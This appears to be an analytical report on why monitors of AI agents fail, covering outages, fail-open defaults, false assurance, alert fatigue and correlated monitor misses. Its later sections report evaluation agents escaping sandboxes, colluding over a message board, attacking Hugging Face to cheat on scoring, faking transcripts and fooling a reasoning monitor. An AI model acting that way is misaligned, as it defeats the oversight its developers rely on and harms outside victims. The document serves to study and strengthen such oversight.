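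Other Cloudflare products failed in different ways. Its login service for company applications refused most people who tried to sign in, but let no intruder through. Its email filter kept delivering messages but detected spam less accurately.

A monitor can therefore fail by returning wrong results as well as by returning none. The effect of a default score depends on what the number means. A score of zero made Cloudflare's customers block everybody, but if a guardrail scores risk and treats zero as harmless, the same fault would let everything through. It could also last much longer, because nobody would see an error page.

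### Why ordinary precautions missed the faults

| Outage | What changed | How it spread | How engineers undid it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection rules | To machines as they came online, for 78 minutes | Withdrew the rules, which did not repair crashed machines | About 99% of machines after ten days |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | A tool for collecting performance data | To all clusters in 29 minutes | Removed the tool after regaining access | All clusters after 4 hours 22 minutes |
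| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A usage policy with blank fields | Worldwide within seconds | Used an off switch | Slowest region after about 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A list of traits used to score requests | To the whole network, with a new list every five minutes | Put back an older list | Core traffic after about 3 hours, everything after 5 hours 38 minutes |

CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare each distributed a data file that crashed existing code. CrowdStrike and Google treated such files less cautiously than code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the Falcon program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent detection rules to every customer. Google released new code region by region but copied policies everywhere at once.

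The difference is justified because a detection rule is most useful in the first hours of a new attack. Cloudflare refreshes its list so often because bot operators keep changing their methods. AI monitors have similar files, such as a guardrail's written policy, and an edit can reach every agent behind the guardrail within seconds without a code review.

CrowdStrike checked its rules before sending them, but its checking program took the number of fields from the same definition as the rules, so it also expected 21 values. CrowdStrike could have found the mistake only by running the rule in the real program. Cloudflare trusted its list because its own systems had produced it. It has since promised to check such files as strictly as files from customers.

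The people who built these systems had decided little about what should happen when a check failed. CrowdStrike had designed Falcon to handle bad rules gracefully. Google's and Cloudflare's programs stopped because nobody had written code to handle the error. In Matsuzaki's sample guardrail function, a blank identifier made the check fail open, whereas blank fields made Google's check fail closed. Even if a company has a policy on this, the outcome may depend on an error the programmer forgot to handle, so the only way to know how a monitor will fail is to break it on purpose in a test.

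### Outages at AI providers

No one appears to have publicly traced an outage at a major AI provider in 2025 or 2026 to a safety classifier. This is weak evidence that such outages don't happen, since providers often don't publish causes. Most of the notices from August to October 2026 in Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History*, a copy of Anthropic's status page, report a rise in errors and later a fix, but give no cause.

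Where Anthropic has named a cause, it has generally been something other than the oversight layer. Anthropic blamed an outside supplier's error for an outage in October 2025 (*Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*), and Pingoru (2026) lists a networking fault as the cause of another in March 2026. The closest case is from October 7, 2026, when Anthropic's systems mistakenly treated some organisations as having reached their spending limits and refused their requests. The faulty check stopped legitimate work, but its purpose was to control spending, not misuse.

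AI providers have also lost service when a supplier's checks failed. Google's outage affected OpenAI, and ilert's *Postmortem Library* lists ChatGPT among the services that recent Cloudflare outages disrupted.

AI systems that review other work also fail. OpenAI's code-review service had elevated error rates for an hour and 39 minutes on July 24, 2026, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated Errors in Codex Review* (2026). IsDown's *Issue affecting some Claude Code services* (2026) lists a fault in June that degraded Anthropic's code and security reviews for about 3.4 hours. During such a fault, a team that requires a review before accepting new code has to wait, while a team that treats the review as optional may accept unreviewed code without noticing.

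### Releasing changes in stages

After their outages, CrowdStrike, OpenAI and Google all promised to release more kinds of changes gradually. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small group of machines first, watches for crashes or a jump in false alarms, and then moves on to larger groups. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the rules.

Releasing the update in stages would very probably have prevented most of the damage in July 2024. The faulty rule crashed a computer the next time Windows reported a certain common kind of event, so a small first group would have revealed the fault quickly. Staging would have worked less reliably at OpenAI, where stored addresses hid the damage for up to 20 minutes. Each stage would have had to last longer than that, and an early stage would have had to include a large cluster. Google had already released its faulty code in stages, but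 this didn't reveal the fault because no policy yet used the code. A stage is a useful test only if the changed part runs under a realistic load for long enough to fail.

Releasing updates in stages delays protection. If a company sends a new rule to 1 percent of its customers, waits an hour, sends it to 10 percent and waits another hour, the other 90 percent get it two hours late. That would be acceptable for most threats, though not for one as fast as the Witty worm. Staging also limits how far a malicious update spreads. I think most companies should accept the delay and keep a faster route for emergencies that requires a second person's approval, so that it doesn't become the normal route.

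At Cloudflare, it would have been enough to use a simpler precaution and have the program reject the unusable file and continue with the last one that worked. Engineers did this by hand about three hours into the outage. For a few hours, an old list of bot traits is nearly as good as a new one, and much better than no scores or wrong ones. The same should be true of most guardrail policies, as long as someone gets an alert that the update failed.

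### Off switches and emergency access

An off switch built in advance helped Google apply a remedy everywhere in 40 minutes. Its engineers spent about ten minutes finding the cause, 15 preparing the switch and 15 applying it. Cloudflare has promised more such switches, but one for its bot-scoring system would not have helped at first, because its engineers didn't know what was wrong. The program that made the faulty list ran every five minutes and sometimes produced a good one, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate infrastructure, also went down by coincidence. It took the engineers about two hours to become confident that the list was to blame.

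OpenAI's engineers, by contrast, knew the cause within minutes but couldn't reach the control plane. OpenAI said it would build "break-glass" access, a way into the control plane that works even when everything else is overloaded. It also planned to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane, and to release bad changes on purpose to test whether its systems detected them and rolled them back.

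Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem. They needed to log in to its dashboard to route their websites around Cloudflare, but the login page used a Cloudflare product that was down. A company that depends on a gateway should be able to change its settings without going through the gateway. Outage alerts also should not depend on the system that is down. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its status page had failed too. Some customers' own monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and had stopped reporting.

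An emergency credential that can bypass the oversight layer is very valuable to a thief. The company can store it offline, require two people to use it, and send an alert whenever it is used. The company also has to plan for what happens after the bypass.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that some customers who left Cloudflare during the outage got their websites back but lost its filtering of malicious traffic. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, a security advisory firm, estimated that several well-known sites went without this filtering for about eight hours. Attackers could see from public address records which sites had left. Cloudflare's newer software had in effect failed closed, and by leaving, these customers made it fail open, under pressure and probably without having planned it. Turner advised them to look for intruders who might have stayed after the protection came back.

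### Moving security software out of the kernel

If Falcon had run as an ordinary program, its crash would probably have left Windows running. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that it kept part of Falcon in the kernel so that it could see every program that starts and every file that changes, block malicious programs before they run, and load early enough to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. It said it was moving functions out of the kernel as Windows made this possible, but that much work remained before a strong security product could run entirely outside it.

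If security software runs outside the kernel, the computer keeps running unprotected when that software crashes, instead of stopping. For a hospital this is usually better, since an hour without security software is less dangerous than an hour without the computer. The benefit is less clear when an attacker can cause the crash. Running outside the kernel also makes the monitor less tamper-proof, because malware can switch off an ordinary program more easily.

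The same choice arises when a company runs its guardrails inside its gateway. If they run in a separate process instead, a crashed guardrail no longer takes down the gateway. But the gateway then needs an explicit rule for what to do when no verdict arrives, and that rule should depend on the request.

### Falling back to something less capable

In the auto mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a classifier decides whether the agent's actions are safe enough to run without asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, if the classifier is overloaded or returns an answer that the program can't interpret, actions that need its approval don't run. The agent can still read files, search, and edit files in its working folder, because these actions never go through the classifier. If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier to read, the user decides instead.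 If no user is present, the run stops.

When the classifier is down, the agent keeps working, but more slowly, and risky actions stay blocked. The design depends on sorting the actions correctly in advance. An edit in the working folder can still do harm, for example by changing a script that someone runs later.

A company can also fall back to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that send some requests to a less capable model, and OpenAI has done something similar in Codex, its coding agent. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a developer's account from April, reports that OpenAI rerouted requests to GPT-5.2, an older model less skilled at hacking, when its monitors detected signs of a possible cyberattack. The customer got a notice and a slower, less capable assistant that was also more likely to refuse security questions.

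For customers, false positives can matter more than outages. A monitor with a false positive rate of 2 percent wrongly stops 20 times as many requests as one that is down 0.1 percent of the time. If an agent takes 50 harmless actions to finish a task, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. If the agent can continue with a weaker model after a false positive, it may still finish the task.

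False alarms aren't spread evenly. Vaughan lists triggers such as code for logins and network protocols, although one user reported a flag during routine work on a user interface. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute all of an account's requests, which for a developer of login software would be a long partial outage. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* acknowledged that the safeguards might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted them, and offered verified security professionals fewer restrictions.

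These fallbacks handle requests that a working monitor has flagged. If the monitor itself is down, a company could similarly send all requests to a model weak enough to run without the monitor. This would require a lot of spare capacity. If the weaker model normally handles 2 percent of requests, its load would rise fiftyfold within minutes, and it might become overloaded, as Google's database did when every copy of Service Control restarted at once. It would be more realistic to serve only urgent customers this way and ask the rest to wait.

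Users can undo any of these arrangements by turning the check off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Most of these users presumably chose that mode because they were tired of approving actions one by one, not because of outages. But a fail-closed check that often breaks gives people another reason to bypass it, and someone who turns it off during an outage may not turn it back on afterwards.

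## False assurance when no alert appears

If someone turns a check off during an outage and forgets to turn it back on, it will produce no alerts. A working check also produces none when nothing harmful has happened. The two situations look the same on a dashboard, so the owner has to work out how much a lack of alerts should reassure them. They can do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

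### What a run without an alert shows

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs (a run is one task from start to finish) and 1 percent of them are harmful. The monitor has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful runs and 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. That leaves 98,210 runs without an alert, of which 200, or about 0.2 percent, are harmful.

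If p is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the general formula is:

P(harmful, given no alert) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table applies it to monitors that differ only in how well they work.

| Monitor | Harmful runs missed, of 1,000 | Chance that a run without an alert is harmful | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
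| Detects 80%, as the company believes | 200 | 0.2% | 45% |
| Really detects 20% | 800 | 0.8% | 17% |
| Switched off | 1,000 | 1% | No alerts |

The owner of the weak monitor has little reason to suspect it. It still raises 1,190 alerts, compared with 1,790 from the better one, and nobody knows in advance how many to expect.

Even with the good monitor, most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that harm is rare. Before monitoring, each run had a 99 percent chance of being harmless, and the absence of an alert raises this to 99.8 percent. That may be enough for a single run, but if runs are independent, the chance of at least one harmful run among 1,000 without an alert is 87 percent.

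An average detection rate can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose five in six harmful runs are clumsy and the monitor catches 95 percent of them, while one in six is careful and it catches only 5 percent of those. The monitor then catches 80 percent of harmful runs overall, but nearly four-fifths of the ones it misses are careful.

A long enough run without alerts suggests that the monitor has stopped working. The good monitor flags about 18 runs in every 1,000, most of them harmless. If it were working, the chance of 200 runs in a row without an alert would be under 3 percent, and for 1,000 runs it would be about one in 70 million. False alarms are a nuisance, but they show that the monitor is on. A very precise monitor that watches for something rare seldom raises an alert even when it works, so its owner needs another way to check it.

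### Alert fatigue

For this kind of work, 45 percent is a good share of alerts to be true. In the coding-agent example at the start, where harmful actions were a hundred times rarer, only one alert in 223 was real. But at ten minutes each, even the good monitor's 1,790 alerts would take nearly 300 hours to review, with more than half of that time spent on harmless runs.

People who get many false alarms start to ignore alarms, which is known as alert fatigue. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a task while alarms went off, and 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were genuine. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine. If reviewers did the same with the good monitor, picking 45 percent of its alerts at random, they would act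 on about 360 of the 1,000 harmful runs instead of 800. The chance that a run nobody acted on was harmful would rise from 0.2 to about 0.65 percent, close to the figure for the weak monitor.

Reviewers can do better than random if they read a little of each exchange before deciding. Dismissing alerts can still become a habit, as it has in some hospitals. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the warnings. Many of those warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often right. But a doctor who has correctly dismissed 50 warnings may dismiss the next one without reading it.

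People miss rare items more often, even when they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked participants to look for tools among other objects in images like those from an airport baggage scanner. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A company that wants to know what its monitor misses might have staff read some of the runs that raised no alert. With the good monitor, staff would read about 490 such runs for each harmful one, and might well miss the harmful one.

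### Automation bias

When a monitor flags nothing, the people overseeing the AI system may stop checking it themselves. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of one's own checking.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some also had a computer that announced events they needed to respond to. The researchers told these students that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students in effect used the computer in place of the gauges. When it failed to announce an event that the gauges showed, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the computer.

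The students were not pilots, but expertise gives only partial protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

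*Automation bias: a systematic review* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of medical decision software and estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent.

There is also some evidence that people lose the habit of looking for problems themselves. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it matters for any company whose staff must take over when a monitor fails.

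An aid that is right far more often than it is wrong can improve people's results overall, even if it sometimes misleads them. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI-supported breast screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 with the standard two readers, and cut the reading work by 44 percent. The experiments above are a reason to worry about monitors that are weaker than their users think, and about the cases that a good monitor misses.

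### Whether safeguards make people take more risks

The reliance effect is broader than automation bias, which affects how people check. It covers any extra risk people take, or any other precaution they drop, because a monitor is present. It is a form of risk compensation, an idea economists and psychologists have debated for 50 years, mostly in relation to cars.

Peltzman (1975) argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that American drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and that this cancelled out the lives saved. A study of Munich taxis by Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), often cited in support, found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as drivers without them.

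Later research mostly contradicted the idea that seat belts make drivers reckless. If they did, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died where belt use rose. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states over time and found no significant increase in these deaths, while deaths among people in cars fell.

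With bicycle helmets, too, one striking experiment found increased risk-taking, but most studies have not. Gamble and Walker (2016) asked 80 adults to play a computer gambling game while wearing either a helmet or a baseball cap, supposedly to hold an eye tracker. The helmet wearers took more risks, even though the helmet gave no protection against losing the game. But Esmaeilikia and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies of helmets and risky behaviour, of which 18 found no support for risk compensation and only two clearly supported it.

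Hedlund (2000), in *Risky business*, offers a way to reconcile such findings. People are more likely to compensate if they notice the safety measure, if it affects them directly, if they have something to gain from taking more risk, and if they are free to change what they do. A driver who wears a belt gains little by driving worse. A developer whose agent has a monitor knows it is there, can give the agent more permissions in a minute, and saves hours by not approving each action. This makes a reliance effect more plausible for AI monitors than for seat belts, though direct measurements are scarce. (The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that organisations behave this way too, running a system harder once they have added backups.)

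False assurance would have to increase the number of harmful runs greatly to cancel out the benefit of a good monitor. If the company prevents the harm in every run its monitor flags, a detection rate of 80 percent leaves a fifth of the harm. The number of harmful runs would then have to grow more than fivefold to leave the company worse off than with no monitor. At a detection rate of 20 percent, an increase of just over a quarter would be enough. Because people respond to the detection rate they believe the monitor has, the worst case is a weak monitor that people think is strong. The customers who relied on zero-retention labels that some providers ignored were in a similar position.

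### OpenAI's isolated agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards used in its customers' models. It relied instead on running each agent in a sealed environment that was supposed to keep it off the internet and away from the other agents.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes what the agents were really doing. About 1,200 of them had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, mostly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

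By then, OpenAI's assumption had been wrong for two months, according to the dates in the technical report it published on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents obtain internet access, and an internal team notices some of this activity around the same time |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and staff investigate but let the test continue |
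| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over a shared internal service, and take it offline |
| July 8 | A day after the tests resume, agents are online and exchanging messages again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to link its agents to the break-in |

The period from the first message to July 20 lasted 69 days, including a short interruption in July. On July 17, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

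OpenAI already had a monitor that reads its agents' written reasoning, or chain of thought, but had mainly used it on internal coding work and was not running it on these tests. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it. On June 27 the security tool raised an alert, and responders identified the test and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to be stopped. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the messages were. OpenAI introduced its 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity after this incident. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

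A monitor that reads an agent's transcript also depends on the transcript being true. METR found that agents had faked parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined. That figure is an estimate, because the investigators used AI agents that were often unreliable to go through the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, adds that these were all small tests that were easy to notice, and that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Both accounts can be true if the agents got some false output written into the stored record but never altered the record itself.

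### Anthropic's offline tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar problems in its own hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day, it had found three cases in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

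Anthropic had assumed that the test machines had no internet access, and had told the models so. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the tests, and neither company knew. The earliest of the three cases dated from April, so the mistake had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

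The review itself then gave some false assurance. It covered 141,006 runs, but the AI agent Anthropic had used to find runs that might have had internet access missed a set of them. No alert came from those runs in July because nobody had scanned them. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Among them was a fourth break-in, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

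*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes the wider search that followed. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that showed some. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. It is much better evidence than the first scan, but Claude never read the other 98 percent of the transcripts, so it could not catch any incident that the scan for internet access missed.

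(A fifth incident, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, was of a different kind. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.)

The cases at both companies look like a reliance effect, because belief in one safeguard made it seem acceptable to do without others. Anthropic writes that running tests without the usual safeguards is safe only if the test is properly contained. Both companies also had another reason to switch off the safeguards that block requests, since a blocked model can't show what it is able to do. But that reason doesn't apply to out-of-band monitors, which would not have affected the results. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

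### How reliable developers think their monitors are

Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two.

The offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this and concluded there was no real harm. Anthropic's staff made a similar mistake. In July they reported that the model believed it was in a simulation, and in September they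 wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based only on what it said.

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended investing in monitoring it but warned that this lets some misbehaviour through and might not last. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) also reported that training a model against a monitor can remove the signs of misbehaviour without removing the behaviour.

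Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on the main alternative, interpretability, which examines a model's internal activity instead of its words. Anthropic already runs monitors based on this work, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is hopeful that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in *Whatever the Odds*, Henry, 2026). By Bayes' rule, if the detection rate could be anything from 20 to 80 percent, the chance that a run without an alert is harmful could be anything from 0.8 to 0.2 percent, and nobody can say where in that range it falls.

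The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view of monitoring as a whole. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, and their efficacy and limits as "poorly understood".

### Checking that a quiet monitor works

The simplest check is a heartbeat, a short message the monitor sends every minute or so to show it is running. If the messages stop, a separate system raises an alarm. This catches a monitor that has crashed or that someone forgot to turn back on. It doesn't catch one that runs but does nothing useful, such as Matsuzaki's sample guardrail with its identifier left blank, or the older Cloudflare software that gave every visitor a score of zero.

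A better heartbeat also includes the number of runs the monitor has examined, so the company can compare it with the number its agents started. If the agents started 100,000 runs and the monitor examined 60,000, somebody should find out why it didn't examine the rest. The count of runs started has to come from a source that covers all the company's agents. At OpenAI, a count limited to coding agents would have matched the monitor's count even though the tests were unmonitored.

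A company can measure a monitor's detection rate with seeded tests, which are harmful cases the company prepares itself, by counting how many the monitor flags. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of no misses in 300 independent tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 percent. So a company that sees no misses in 300 tests can say with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 percent. When there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a miss.

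A few successful tests are weak evidence that a scan rarely misses incidents. Anthropic's wide scan found all four incidents the company already knew about, which is reassuring, but a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. With 95 percent confidence, four successes in four tests only show that the miss rate is below about 53 percent.

The result also applies only to cases like those tested. A monitor that catches clumsy attacks but misses careful ones will pass any number of tests that use only clumsy attacks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the monitor. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only cases that somebody noticed. Red-teaming is the best source of careful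 attacks, and auditing ordinary traffic may reveal kinds of cases that no one thought to test.

Isolation needs testing as well. Before each run, a program inside the sealed environment can try to reach an outside address and confirm that the attempt fails. Anthropic says validating the internet access paths in advance would have helped, and for a connection that was simply open, this would very likely have been enough. It would have helped OpenAI less, because its agents used flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate program should touch, and programs that regularly probe its controls.

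Seeded tests are most informative if they pass through the human reviewers too. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags and recording whether the screener notices. This also makes real cases feel less rare. In the example where one alert in 223 was real, adding 300 seeded cases to the 100,000 actions would mean that about one alert in eight was either real or a test. The tests take up reviewers' time, and a reviewer who learns to recognise them will do well on them without getting better at catching real cases. Somebody also has to know which cases are tests, so that nobody shuts down a working system because of one.

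Outsiders can judge a monitor only if its developer publishes the results, including how much of the company's traffic the monitor covers. OpenAI has published such a figure. Blockchain News reports that a monitor using GPT-5.4 covered more than 99.9 percent of the traffic it was meant for and caught every case that employees had reported on their own. But that traffic came from internal coding agents, so the coverage figure doesn't apply to research tests like those in July. The cases employees reported were also ones people can spot without a monitor, so they were probably easier to catch than average.

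Anyone reporting a coverage figure therefore needs to say what it is a percentage of. If coding agents did 60 percent of a company's agent work and nothing monitored the rest, a monitor that covered all of the coding work and detected 80 percent of harmful runs there would detect 48 percent of harmful runs overall. This assumes that harm is equally common in both kinds of work. The chance that a run without an alert was harmful would be about 0.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

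monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test such claims directly. The first claim on their list is that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models, and the second is that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, carries out evaluations like this and has announced a pilot with OpenAI, so it has an interest in the idea. But an outside evaluator who asked in June for a list of every place where OpenAI ran agents, and checked which of them had a monitor, could have found the gap without knowing anything about how the agents would exploit it.

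## Several monitors with the same weakness

A company that finds its monitor misses too much will often add a second one. If each monitor misses 10 percent of harmful cases and their misses are independent, only 1 percent get past both. But two monitors may rely on the same model or the same logs, and some cases are hard for any monitor to recognise. The second monitor then catches much less of what the first one missed.

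### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers call one fault that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model is one of the oldest ways to allow for it. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures has a common cause and affects all the components together, while the rest are independent. If two monitors each miss a fraction q of harmful cases, then:

P(both miss) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

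With q at 10 percent and β at 0.3, the first term is 3 percent and the second is 0.49 percent, so about 3.5 percent of cases get past both monitors. The table extends the formula to a third monitor.

| Monitors, each missing 10% | All miss if β = 0 | All miss if β = 0.1 | All miss if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |

Adding monitors shrinks only the second term. With β at 0.3, even 100 monitors would together miss 3 percent.

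β can be high even if the monitors have no software or supplier in common. Take the earlier example of a monitor that catches 95 percent of clumsy attacks but only 5 percent of careful ones, and so misses 20 percent overall. Suppose a second company builds another monitor with the same strengths, and the two err independently on each kind of attack. Independence overall would mean that both miss 4 percent of attacks. In fact they both miss about 15 percent, nearly all of them careful attacks, which is what the formula gives for a β of 0.75.

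### How engineers estimate β

The direct method is to collect failure reports and work out which failures had a common cause. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They estimated β at 11 to 20 percent for equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, whereas the industry's handbook gave 5 to 7 percent. Earlier calculations therefore probably overstated the safety of backup systems. The figures varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause failures for certain equipment.

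Such data are scarce even in industries that have collected them for decades. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 164 common-cause events at US nuclear plants from 1997 to 2001, but only 13 from 2017 to 2020. Having fewer events is good for safety but makes the estimates less certain.

When engineers have no failure data, they score a system's defences with a checklist. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes one method, which grades eight attributes, including separation, testing and safety culture. For hardware, the worst grade on all eight gives a β of 0.3, and the best gives 0.001. Shorthill and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.999 for software, because identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes.

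Neither method transfers well to AI monitors, which have no long failure record and no calibrated checklist. A new model version can also change β. But a company can use the seeded tests described earlier to measure how often monitors miss the same cases, which is much easier than waiting for real failures. If it gives two monitors 1,000 harmful test cases and each misses 100, including 35 that both miss, then β is about 0.3.

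### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In the 1970s and 1980s, some computer scientists hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote, a method called N-version programming. They hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a program they had tested much more heavily.

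Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Some students had made the same mistake. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Knight and Leveson later found that in other cases, programs with seemingly unrelated mistakes failed on the same inputs because those inputs were hard to handle correctly. AI monitors could miss the same things in this way even if their developers never used the same data or code.

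Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment tested a casual process and "classroom programmers". They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates had been reported, and that the critics had not tested whether versions failed independently. A NASA-led group tested this with 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence. I think Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument, although a stricter process might still make versions fail together less often.

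They never claimed that several versions are useless. In their experiment, groups of three programs that decided by vote failed on 0.004 percent of cases, about 18 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. So a second monitor may well help, but a company shouldn't multiply the two monitors' miss rates and put the result in a safety case.

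### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Many AI monitors are language models trained on much of the same text with similar methods. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) argues that capable models tend to make similar mistakes, which weakens the case for using one model to oversee another. The paper's measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, so two models don't count as alike just because both get most answers right.

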